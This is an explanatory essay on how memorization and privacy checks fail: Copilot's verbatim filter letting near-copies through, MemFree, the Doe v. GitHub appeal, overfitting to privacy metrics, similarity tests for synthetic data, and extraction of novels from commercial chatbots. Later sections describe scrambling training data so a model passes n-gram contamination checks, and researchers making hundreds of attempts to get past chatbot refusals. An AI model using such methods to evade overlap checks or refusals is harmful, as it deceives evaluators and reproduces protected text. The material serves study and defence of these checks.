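The lawsuit contains similar examples. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, the programmers describe typing the opening of their own files and receiving the next part with cosmetic differences. They chose prompts likely to produce copying, and they defend this in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* by arguing that the Supreme Court permits testing to expose ongoing violations. The tests show that Copilot could produce a near-copy without any search for a way past the filter, but not how often an ordinary programmer receives one.

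The filter also makes the model look more evasive than it is, because users see only the suggestions that pass. Suppose Copilot completes a well-known passage 100 times and produces 70 exact copies, 20 near-copies and 10 pieces of new code. The filter hides the exact copies, so 20 of the 30 suggestions users see are near-copies. Users might conclude that Copilot usually changes the passage just enough to pass the filter, even though 70 of its 100 completions were exact copies.

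### How MemFree turns a copy into a near-copy

Copilot's training data and filter were both secret, so Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree to study the problem on models with public training data. Checking every new token against hundreds of gigabytes of text would be slow, so they used a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits. Adding a ten-token run to the table switches on a few bits. To look up a run, the program checks the corresponding bits, and if any is off, the run isn't in the table. MemFree therefore blocks every listed run and occasionally an unlisted one. The table for about 800 gigabytes of text took up 1.6 gigabytes.

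An example with invented numbers shows what happens when MemFree blocks a token. Suppose a model has memorized a passage and the next word is "and". The model gives "and" a probability of 0.90, the equivalent "&" 0.06, and all other tokens together 0.04. If "and" would complete a listed run, MemFree removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.10:

"&": 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60

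all other tokens: 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40

Greedy decoding now chooses "&". This breaks the match, so the filter cannot intervene again until the model is about to write a tenth consecutive token from the original after the "&". If the altered text still cues the memorized passage, the model resumes reproducing it.

If every run in the passage is on the list and the prompt is the text just before it, MemFree will block the 1st, 11th, 21st, 31st and 41st tokens of a fifty-token continuation. If an equivalent is available each time, greedy decoding reproduces the other 45 tokens unchanged. Random sampling would choose the equivalent at all five points only about 8% of the time (0.60⁵), and any other choice might lead the model away from the passage.

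Before the filter intervened, the model already made "&" one and a half times as likely as all the other alternatives combined. MemFree rules out one token without changing the odds among the rest, so that ratio stayed the same afterwards.

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four models from GPT-Neo, an open family trained on the Pile. The models ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The researchers used 30,000 passages of 150 tokens, grouped by how often each occurs in the Pile. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and had it generate the next 50 using greedy decoding. MemFree made the output much less similar to the original when the unfiltered model would have copied closely, and changed little otherwise.

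Without the MemFree filter, larger models copied more. With it, the BLEU score stayed near 0.6 for all four sizes, below the researchers' 0.75 threshold for counting a continuation as memorized. Recognisable near-copies were therefore exceptions, and many of them were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, MemFree increased the output's similarity to the original by over 0.1. Perhaps the unfiltered output had diverged from the passage, and blocking a token happened to make the model return to it.

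### Whether the models cheated

Ippolito and colleagues write that the models get past MemFree "all by themselves", which is true in the sense that nobody had to alter the prompts. If "cheating" means changing behaviour in order to pass, the GPT-Neo models did not cheat, because their training ended before anyone attached MemFree. A model whose training rewarded paraphrase would be a different case.

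The researchers' measurements without a filter are also evidence against saying that the models "gamed" one. Exact matching missed up to half of the continuations they counted as memorized. No filter was running, so the models cannot have produced these near-copies in response to one.

Model size is weaker evidence. If these models were using skill to get past the filter, one might expect the larger ones to do it better, but their filtered output was no closer to the original than the smaller models' was. However, all four models are small by current standards, and the score is an average that could hide a few very close copies.

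One could object that greedy decoding is itself an optimizer, because it always picks the most probable token available. With MemFree attached, it searches only among the tokens that pass the filter, so the near-copy results from an optimization that the filter constrains.

This is correct, but the decoder searches for likely text. Every token that MemFree leaves available passes equally well, even one that begins an entirely new sentence, so passing cannot explain why the decoder chose "&" over the others. It chose "&" because the model gave it a higher probability. That probability comes from the original training, which rewarded the model for predicting text such as the memorized passage. If MemFree recorded which tokens fail but stopped blocking them, the decoder would go straight back to "and".

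A route planner works in a similar way. If a council closes a road to keep traffic out of a neighbourhood, the planner may send drivers down the next street over, which defeats the purpose of the closure. The planner picks the fastest open route, and would have picked the same one if a flood had closed the road. A more thorough search for likely text would probably find near-copies more often than greedy decoding does, even though it too would give no weight to passing the filter.

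Adaptation is harder to rule out in Copilot. GitHub could already detect recitation in 2021 and said it would keep working to reduce it, so information about matches could have reached the people who trained or configured later versions. Only the companies know whether it did. But Copilot's near-copies resemble those from GPT-Neo, whose training had no connection to MemFree, so a model that never adapted to the filter could have produced them. The resemblance does not prove that Copilot's model never adapted.

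### Did GitHub tune the temperature?

The programmers offered another explanation in paragraph 134 of the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in June 2023. The paragraph calls Copilot's tendency to make small changes "a feature, not a bug" and alleges that GitHub set Copilot's temperature to produce small cosmetic variations "as often as possible". This would let GitHub deliver working copies of licensed code while saying that only 1% of suggestions were verbatim. The programmers made the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believed it but did not know it first-hand.

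Temperature is a number that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of tokens. To apply a temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At T = 1, the token probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable.

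We can use the same invented probabilities to check whether the alleged tuning could work, with the remaining 0.04 split equally among four tokens. Suppose the passage is 40 tokens long, or about 150 characters, and the model has the same probabilities at every step, even after a token changes. A near-copy here replaces at least one token with an equivalent and keeps the rest of the original. It would pass a filter that blocks only verbatim 150-character matches.

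| Temperature | Memorized token | Equivalent token | Any other token | Exact copy of the passage | Near-copy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 96.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5% | 18% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | 25% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

So the allegation is technically possible. With these numbers, near-copies are most common at a temperature of about 0.75, and a company that counted them at several settings could find that peak. But temperature is a crude tool, because raising it makes mistakes more likely as well as harmless variations. Between temperatures of 1 and 2, the equivalent token becomes two and a half times as likely, while the chance of any other token rises sixfold, and in code many of those would be errors. The best setting would also vary by passage, because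 those the model has memorized more strongly need a higher temperature before variations appear.

Even if Copilot's temperature were close to the peak, that would not prove the allegation, because a company might choose a moderate temperature to give users varied and useful suggestions. Near-copies also don't depend on temperature, since the GPT-Neo models produced theirs with greedy decoding, which involves no random variation.

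GitHub's incentives were mixed. Near-copies that passed the filter would have helped it report a low rate of verbatim copying. But the *First Amended Complaint* quotes terms from December 2022 in which GitHub promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, up to a limit, if they had turned on all the filters. Under those terms, a near-copy that passed could have cost GitHub money. The programmers read the promise as an admission that Copilot caused legal problems, and say GitHub has since removed it.

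The allegation remains unproven. The *Second Amended Complaint*, filed in January 2024, repeats the passage on the filter nearly word for word, but the temperature allegation no longer follows it. Instead, the programmers argue that GitHub would not need a blocking option unless Copilot produced exact copies, and they object that only users can turn the option on. The change may have been tactical. The companies were arguing that only identical copies could break the law in question, and claiming that GitHub had maximised small differences would not have helped the programmers answer that.

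GitHub's internal records could settle whether it tuned the temperature to produce near-copies. If it did, somebody must have measured near-copies, or some close substitute, at different settings. The most direct evidence would be a test report in which employees compared temperatures by how much recognisable code got past the filter, together with a decision to use the setting that let the most through. Other evidence would be that GitHub accepted less useful suggestions to use that setting, or changed the temperature when it introduced the filter. Ideally, one would also know whether GitHub would have chosen a different temperature for a filter with a different match length. Records showing that employees compared settings only by how often users accepted suggestions would count against the allegation.

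The records might also show an intermediate case, in which GitHub chose the temperature for usefulness, noticed that near-copies were passing the filter and left the setting alone. GitHub would then have tolerated the filter's gap without searching for it, though its critics might find that just as objectionable.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The programmers sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a United States law, rather than for ordinary copyright infringement. The section prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, which is information attached to a work, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. The programmers said that Copilot reproduced their code without this information.

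The district court dismissed this claim because the complaint did not allege an identical copy, and held that a nearly identical one was not enough. This rule has the same weakness as a verbatim filter. The programmers argued on appeal that it would let a defendant avoid liability by changing one word on a page, according to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*. By then the companies had conceded that the law does not require identical copies, and the *Appellants’ Reply Brief* urged the court to reverse the dismissal on that ground.

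On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the requirement of literal identity but upheld the dismissal. Judge Miller wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the programmers' own allegations describe Copilot as creating new works that never contained the copyright information, so there was nothing to remove.

In the court's view, removal means taking information off an existing copy. National Law Review's *AI Learning or AI Copying* gives the court's example of someone who reprints a photograph and crops out the printed credit. This removes the credit, whereas creating a new work that never carried one does not. The court said that two works "need not be literally identical" to support an inference of removal, and minor cosmetic changes will not necessarily protect a defendant who reproduces an existing work. But the complaint described a model that infers statistical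 patterns from code and predicts the most likely answer to a prompt. The court contrasted this with a search engine, which retrieves stored copies.

This contrast is less clear when a model has memorized the code and can reproduce it exactly, because the process is still probabilistic but the result is much like retrieval. The court was reviewing a dismissal, so it relied on the complaint's account of how Copilot works and did not weigh technical evidence about memorization. National Law Review notes that the court's reasoning allows a different result if a system reproduces an existing copy and omits the information attached to it. A future plaintiff might try to show that a model's weights contain such a copy.

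The court declined to decide whether Copilot's output could infringe copyright. It said the output might be substantially similar to protected code, but similarity without attribution does not by itself violate section 1202(b). It also declined to consider whether the companies broke the law by removing copyright information from code before training on it, because the programmers had forfeited that argument in the district court.

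The court also did not determine who or what caused the variations. Section 1202(b) covers only intentional removal, so evidence that GitHub had tuned the temperature to disguise copies might have helped to show intent. But the court had concluded that the complaint described no removal, so it did not need to ask why some suggestions differed slightly from the originals. Its decision is compatible with the model never having adapted to the filter, and also with GitHub having chosen its settings to get past it.

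The programmers' claims for breach of contract are still pending in the district court, according to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*. The programmers say in the *Second Amended Complaint* that their licences require attribution for modified code as well as exact copies. If the court accepts this reading, a near-copy without attribution could breach a licence even if nobody tried to get it past the filter.

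## What happens when developers tune a system until its metric passes?

Developers routinely tune software against a metric, and this can produce a misleading score even when nobody intends to mislead. A team picks a defence, a test and some settings, then measures and revises until a version passes. It publishes or ships that version, often without saying how many others failed. The programmers who sued GitHub never showed that anyone had tuned Copilot's temperature to get copies past its filter.

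In the most innocent case, a team compares many versions on one small test and keeps the best, whose score is partly luck. A team may also settle on a test because it is cheap to run, familiar or likely to give a good score, and never try a harsher one. In deliberate evasion, the developers know which leaks the test misses and change the system so that it leaks in those ways.

The published score may look the same in all these cases. Repeating the test on new records exposes lucky selection, and a different test of the same goal can expose a convenient choice of test. To establish evasion, an investigator usually needs to know what the developers tried and what they knew.

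### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a team builds twenty variants of a privacy defence and tests each on 200 records. Every variant truly leaks 5% of records, so none is better than the others. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of twenty measurements falls on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

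5% − 1.87 × 1.54% ≈ 2.1%

The team could report in good faith that its best variant leaks about 2% of records, although nothing has improved. (The normal curve fits such small counts imperfectly, and the exact binomial calculation gives 2.4%.)

A pass mark has a similar effect. If a variant passes with six or fewer leaks (3% of the test), each variant has a 12% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is 93%.

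In practice, variants of one system tend to leak the same records, so luck has less effect than in these figures. If all twenty leaked the same test records, the team would gain nothing by choosing among them.

Testing the winning variant on 200 new records removes the advantage, because its expected score returns to 5%. A larger first test would also reduce the advantage. With 2,000 records per variant, the best of twenty would score about 4.1%.

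A fresh sample does not help when the metric measures the wrong thing. Suppose some of the variants change one word in every copied passage, and the test counts only exact matches. Those variants will do well on the first 200 records and equally well on the next 20,000. The score is an accurate count of exact matches, but it leaves out nearly identical passages, which also matter to anyone worried about copying.

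### The cost of reusing a test

Developers usually use what they learned from one test to design the next version, then test it on the same records. The danger depends on how much they learn from each result. If the testers give them a list of the ten records that leaked, they can write a special rule for each one and score zero in the next round, even though the system would still leak 5% of new records.

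Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis, in *The Reusable Holdout*. If a team fixes k questions before using a test set of n records to answer them, the largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n). If each question can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow as √(k / n). Ignoring constants, 100 questions and 10,000 records could produce errors of about 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

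One remedy is to use a new test set for every round, but this quickly becomes expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed keeping one test set behind a procedure that limits what developers learn from it. The procedure computes each score on both the developers' own data and the hidden test set. If the two scores roughly agree, it returns the developers' score, which reveals almost nothing new. If they disagree, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developers need new test data.

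The method works for the same reason that differential privacy does. When an answer barely depends on any one record, developers cannot tune the system to that record. However, the noise makes small improvements harder to see, and the method protects only against overfitting to the sample. If a team counted exact matches when it should count near-copies, the method would return a reliable count of exact matches but still miss the near-copies.

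### Five defences under a stronger test

The best evidence on how privacy defences perform outside their usual tests comes from image classifiers. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined five defences that give up differential privacy's guarantee in the hope of better accuracy. They rebuilt each defence and trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes.

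Aerni and colleagues used LiRA, a strong form of membership inference. The attacker trains many models, some with a given record and some without, and learns how each group typically responds to it. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles. Aerni and colleagues report the share of training records that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags at most one in a thousand of the records that weren't used in training.

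They found three faults in earlier evaluations, the most important being that they averaged leakage over the whole dataset. To show why this fails, they describe a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data. This destroys that person's privacy, but adding records to the test can make the average leakage arbitrarily small. Ordinary models show a milder version of the same pattern. Across 20,000 undefended models, the attack identified about 4% of training images overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

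Earlier evaluations also used weak attacks, or attacks that ignored how the defence worked. HAMP, one of the five defences, randomises the confidence scores a model reports but keeps its ranking of the possible answers. The LiRA attack relies on those scores, so it did badly. Aerni and colleagues instead gave the model 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each picture and recorded only whether it classified each one correctly. This nearly tripled the share of training images they could identify.

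The remaining fault was comparing the defences with an inaccurate alternative, which partly explains why the defences looked good. None of the five earlier evaluations included a differentially private model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although such models can be much more accurate if developers accept a weak privacy guarantee.

Measuring each record's risk separately would require training thousands of models for each defence. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 "canaries", records chosen to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones, and trained 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. For most defences the canaries were images with wrong labels, which a model can reproduce only by memorizing them. The table compares LiRA on ordinary images with the stronger test, which uses canaries and, where needed, an attack adapted to the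 defence.

| Defence | How it is meant to protect records | Identified, standard test | Identified, stronger test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Lowers confidence in training and randomises the reported scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling below a set level | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Teaches a final model using answers from models that had not seen the record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
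| Data-free distillation | Teaches a final model using synthetic images only | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns image features without using labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Same idea, different training method | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | Limits each record's effect and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
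| Differentially private training, less noise | Same | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

The stronger test changed the defences' ranking as well as their leakage figures. Data-free distillation had the lowest leakage of the five defences on the standard test and the second highest on the stronger one. Differentially private training did better than every defence of similar accuracy, even with settings too weak to give a useful guarantee. But when Aerni and colleagues pushed its accuracy to 91.8%, the attack identified 63.2% of the canaries.

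Much of the increase comes from measuring the most exposed records instead of the average one. The results for SELENA show this clearly because the attack, LiRA, stayed the same throughout. It identified 6.8% of ordinary images, 13.8% of mislabelled ones, and 52.7% of mislabelled ones that could have a duplicate elsewhere in the training data. SELENA never queries a model on a record it was trained on, but it does query that model on the duplicate, and the answer leaks the wrong label. A person with an unusual record would care about the 52.7% figure, while someone estimating how many people an attack would affect might reasonably prefer the 6.8% figure.

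The experiment covers one image dataset, and the figures for self-supervised learning apply to an attacker who can inspect part of the model directly. Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks or canaries are the best possible, so real leakage could be higher than they measured.

### Did the developers overfit?

These results show that the usual tests were inadequate, but not that developers overfitted to them. Showing overfitting would require a record of the versions the developers tried and how the scores affected their choices. The five defences also came about in quite different ways.

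HAMP comes closest to a system designed around its test. Randomizing the confidence scores hides the signal that standard attacks use but leaves much of the memorization in place. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. However, developers could have chosen the same design in good faith if they believed that real attackers would also rely on confidence scores.

Self-supervised learning is unlikely to have been overfitted to a privacy metric, since its inventors did not design it as a privacy defence. Aerni and colleagues included it to show how a standard attack can fail on an unusual training method. They also knew of no earlier work testing data-free distillation with membership inference. Some researchers had argued that it was private because its synthetic images looked unlike the originals. In both cases, the gap between the score and the real leakage existed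 before anyone had a membership score to improve.

SELENA's designers had considered duplicates of mislabelled records and thought them unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues then found examples in CIFAR-10. The designers made a mistaken assumption about the data, which is a different failure from keeping whichever version scored best.

A better attack can also become the metric that developers tune against. In *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Swedish institute RISE used LiRA to find the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. They protected those images during training by adding noise or changing their weight, then used LiRA again to measure the benefit. They report that the risk fell by at least a factor of ten with little effect on accuracy. This is a sensible way to design a defence, but testing it with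 a different kind of attack would give more independent evidence that it works.

### Passing a definition of "not in the training data"

Language model developers often need to say whether a text was in the training data, such as when a publisher complains or a benchmark score looks suspiciously high. A common method is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Under one strict version, developers choose a value of n and count a text as part of the training data if it shares even one n-gram with any training document.

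In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested what this definition misses. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and searched for 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed more than 150,000. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

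When the researchers deleted only exact 50-token matches from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%. Under the weaker filters, many of the completed passages were well-known texts such as famous quotations. For each one the researchers looked up, the training data still contained slightly different copies that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, the completed passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

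Nobody put those leftover copies there to defeat the filter. A developer could delete every exact match of a passage, truthfully report that the passage was no longer in the training data by that definition, and still release a model that reproduces it.

Liu and colleagues then produced the same result on purpose. They took three recent texts, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced tokens at different positions with random ones, often enough that no run of n original tokens remained. In others they randomly changed the case of letters, which changes how the text divides into tokens. After a little further training on these versions, models could complete the original text, although it shared no n-gram with the new training data.

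Replacing tokens with random ones worked very well. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete one target exactly, although about half the tokens in each version were random. The model could recover the text because different versions preserved different parts of it. Cutting the text into short chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

A dishonest developer could use this method to train on a benchmark's questions and still pass an overlap check. Liu and colleagues raise that possibility but present no evidence that any company has done it. Their two experiments show why the finished model is weak evidence of intent. In both, a model recites a text that the n-gram check classifies as absent from its training data. Ordinary duplication produced this result in the first experiment, while the second used a program written to avoid matches. An investigator who found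 thousands of scrambled versions of one article in a training set would have good reason to suspect such a program.

Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to the definition, which compares strings and leaves out data preparation. Making the damaged versions requires the original, so the prepared data carries information about the text to the model. Choosing a smaller n catches more copies, but it also counts more ordinary phrases as evidence of membership.

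### Synthetic data that passes every similarity test

A similar problem affects synthetic data, which organisations use to share the patterns in sensitive tables without sharing the real rows. A hospital might train a generator on patient records and publish the artificial records it produces. Before publication, someone has to check that the artificial records do not reveal the real ones.

The most popular check is the distance to closest record, or DCR. For each synthetic row, it finds the most similar training row and measures how different the two are:

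DCR(s) = the smallest distance between synthetic row s and any training row

The usual test compares these distances with those for a holdout set of real rows that the generator never saw. The synthetic data passes if its fifth percentile, the distance below which the closest 5% of rows fall, is at least as large as the holdout set's. The test is meant to check that synthetic rows are no closer to the training data than other real people's rows are.

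Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve companies that sold synthetic data tools. All twelve used similarity metrics or filters, and five did not offer differential privacy. They then constructed datasets that pass three common similarity tests and still expose people. An exact copy of the holdout set passes because the tests use that set's distances to the training data as their benchmark, yet publishing the copy would release half of the sensitive records. Another dataset contains almost exact copies of every outlier, and passes because it also contains enough identical harmless rows to dominate the statistics.

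Ganev and De Cristofaro chose those examples to break the tests, but ordinary generators can fail in the same way. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) combined three generators with three datasets and produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables. In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed the DCR test and two related ones. Membership inference still worked well against some records, with an AUC above 0.8. In one combination, they tested all 1,000 training records and found that 54 were this exposed.

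The DCR test can miss an obvious leak. In one set of United States census records, only one person's native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained with that person's record produced the value in 92% of their synthetic tables, while generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value could infer that the person was in the training data. DCR missed this because it weights all columns similarly, so one revealing entry hardly changes the distance between rows.

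Adjusting the pass mark did not help. In the combination that Yao and colleagues examined, every table passed at every percentile they used, from the lowest to the tenth. They found similar failures with newer diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Tables from these models with a higher average distance did not tend to leak less, and for one model they tended to leak more, though each comparison covered only ten tables.

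Yao and colleagues did not search for generators that would fool DCR, so no optimizer is needed to explain these leaks. They also report that many recent papers on diffusion models support their privacy claims with DCR alone. A researcher who does this may simply be using the metric reviewers expect. But a researcher who sees membership inference succeed and then reports only DCR has made a convenient choice, and perhaps a dishonest one.

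Similarity scores can also leak information. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe an attacker who asks how many synthetic rows exactly match the training data, adds a target person's row to the synthetic table and asks again. If the count changes, the person was in the training data. In their experiments, a more elaborate attack that repeatedly queried the generator and the metrics reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers. Both attacks need access to the scores, which some companies show users as evidence of privacy. They do not apply to someone who receives only a single published table.

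Deleting synthetic rows that match real ones too closely can make privacy worse. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021), which proposes holdout testing, also recognises this danger. If a generator can produce every plausible row except those of real people, the rows missing from a large enough sample identify those people.

### The case for imperfect metrics

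Developers have good reasons to use these metrics anyway. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes DCR as quantitative and easy to interpret, and says its purpose is to catch training data that someone has slightly altered and presented as synthetic. DCR can do this, and Yao and colleagues accept that distance metrics detect the most severe failures, such as a synthetic table made up mostly of copies.

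The membership attack also takes far more computation than a distance check. For their main experiment, Yao and colleagues used 1,000 models to build the attack and another 1,000 to evaluate it, and they had to repeat the work for each target record. A distance check needs only the synthetic table and the real ones. A team that changes its generator every day cannot run the full attack each time, and without some other measurement it would have to rely on impressions. Impressions can be badly wrong, as they were for the researchers who judged data-free distillation by looking at its images.

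This defence supports using an easily computed metric to reject bad versions early, but it gives much less support to treating a pass as proof of privacy. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that DCR averages over people, although privacy requires protecting each of them, and that it can exaggerate the risk when real records naturally lie close together. A team that tunes hard to pass a DCR test might therefore discard useful data that exposes nobody and release a table that exposes someone unusual.

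A reasonable compromise is for developers to tune on the metric that takes less compute and run a stronger attack only on the version they plan to release. The canary method reduces the compute needed for that attack, since it can use 64 models instead of thousands. The compromise works best if the people who run the final test don't give developers detailed results after every attempt, because developers would otherwise tune to that test too.

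### What differential privacy leaves to the developer

Differential privacy avoids much of this trouble because its guarantee comes from a proof about the training procedure, so developers cannot improve it by finding a weak attack or a lucky set of test records. It also protects unusual records, whose leakage can be hidden by an average. But developers still choose how strong the guarantee should be, and a weak one may provide very little protection.

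The privacy budget ε limits how well any membership attack can do:

share of members identified ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly flagged + δ

Suppose δ is negligible and the attacker wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. With ε = 1, the attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 4, the limit is 5.5%. With ε = 8, the formula gives a number above 100%, so it places practically no limit on an attack at that error rate. All three cases count as differentially private, so a company could satisfy a rule requiring differential privacy without protecting anyone much.

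A model with a weak guarantee can still leak little. Of the two differentially private models in the table, the noisier had an ε above 3,000 and the other an ε above 100 million, yet Aerni and colleagues identified only 2.7% and 9.5% of the canaries, respectively. But those percentages come from attacks rather than the proof, so a developer who relies on them is using differentially private training as another empirical defence, and has the same reasons to worry about weak tests and lucky results.

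Developers also choose the unit that the guarantee protects. Anyone whose data spans many units gets a weaker guarantee, as with the telephone number in fifty documents. A company that trains on private messages could correctly advertise either an ε of 0.05 per message or an ε of 10 for a person who wrote 200 messages. The second number is the relevant one if the worry is that a model might reveal whether a particular person's messages were used.

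Tuning on private data also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a team trains twenty models on the same private records with ε = 1 each and uses the results to choose among them, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 20. More careful methods can give a lower total, but the team cannot report only the ε of the model it chose. Privacy checks on the finished system can also undo the guarantee. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that their attacks still worked on differentially private generators when the company also provided exact similarity scores, because those scores were computed from the private data without noise. To judge a claim of differential privacy, an outsider therefore needs to know ε, δ, the unit protected, and every use the developers made of the private records, including in safety tests.

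## What does a user's bypass show about the model, and what about the user?

A user who gets a chatbot to print a chapter of a copyrighted novel may have tried hundreds of prompts first. The user chose those prompts in response to refusals, and would have chosen different ones against a different safeguard. But if the prompts didn't contain the chapter's text, the system must have supplied it.

The text could have come from the prompt, the model's weights, or a web page that the chatbot fetched while answering. Only text from the weights is evidence of memorization. When the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI, it showed the Delhi High Court answers from ChatGPT that resembled its articles. According to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, most of those articles appeared after the models' training data ended. The judge's preliminary view was that the similarities came from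 web retrieval.

### How many tries a passage takes

The usual extraction test asks the model once, with greedy decoding, and records success or failure. Commercial chatbots often choose tokens at random, however, and users can ask again. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore measure how many tries a passage takes. If one try produces the passage with probability q, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For the chance of at least one success to reach p,

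1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, so n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

With q = 0.001 and p = 0.9, this gives 2,301.4, so a user needs 2,302 tries for a 90% chance of seeing the passage. The first success takes 1/q, or 1,000, tries on average.

Researchers who can see the model's token probabilities don't have to make all those tries. They can multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens to get q, then use the formula. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the calculation.

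One example comes from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token ending and then went wrong, because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Random sampling chose the correct token often enough to reproduce the whole ending 16.2% of the time. A user would therefore need about six tries on average to get the whole ending, and 14 for a 90% chance of getting it.

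In another test, on 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, an American energy company, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and random sampling with enough tries could extract 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what ordinary users see. When only passages with at least an even chance of appearing were counted, random sampling from the smaller model needed more than 17 tries to beat the greedy figure.

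In this calculation, n measures the user's effort, while q depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. A company can limit n by capping queries. With q = 0.001, a user allowed 100 tries has a 9.5% chance of getting the passage. If fifty users each make 100 tries, the chance that at least one of them gets it is over 99%.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Users who learn from refusals can improve their prompts, so they may need far fewer tries than it predicts. Someone who copies a working bypass from a friend may need only one try, even if the friend spent a week finding it. The number of attempts a user makes can therefore understate how much searching a bypass took.

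### Four commercial systems and one novel

Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial systems, whose token probabilities researchers usually cannot see. They gave each system the opening sentence or two of a book. If the system continued correctly, they kept asking for more without supplying further text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly and came in the right order.

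The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| System | Attempts to get past the first refusal | Requests to continue | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
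| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request directly, so the researchers did not have to search for a bypass at that stage. They did adjust later requests and settings for each system, partly to avoid output filters, so "None needed" applies only to the start of the extraction.

The number of attempts mainly reflects how well a system's safeguards resisted the opening request. The share recovered also depends on later refusals, so neither figure directly measures how much the model has memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of extracted text. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, though they also had to supply each chapter's first sentence. The 4.0% is therefore a minimum for how much GPT-4.1 had memorized.

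Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the systems, because the settings differed and most of the published figures come from the single run that recovered the most text. They mainly chose books that an open model from Meta was known to have memorized heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main exception. It reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them in the public domain.

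The results also describe the products only as they were when tested. Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface by the end of November 2025, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December.

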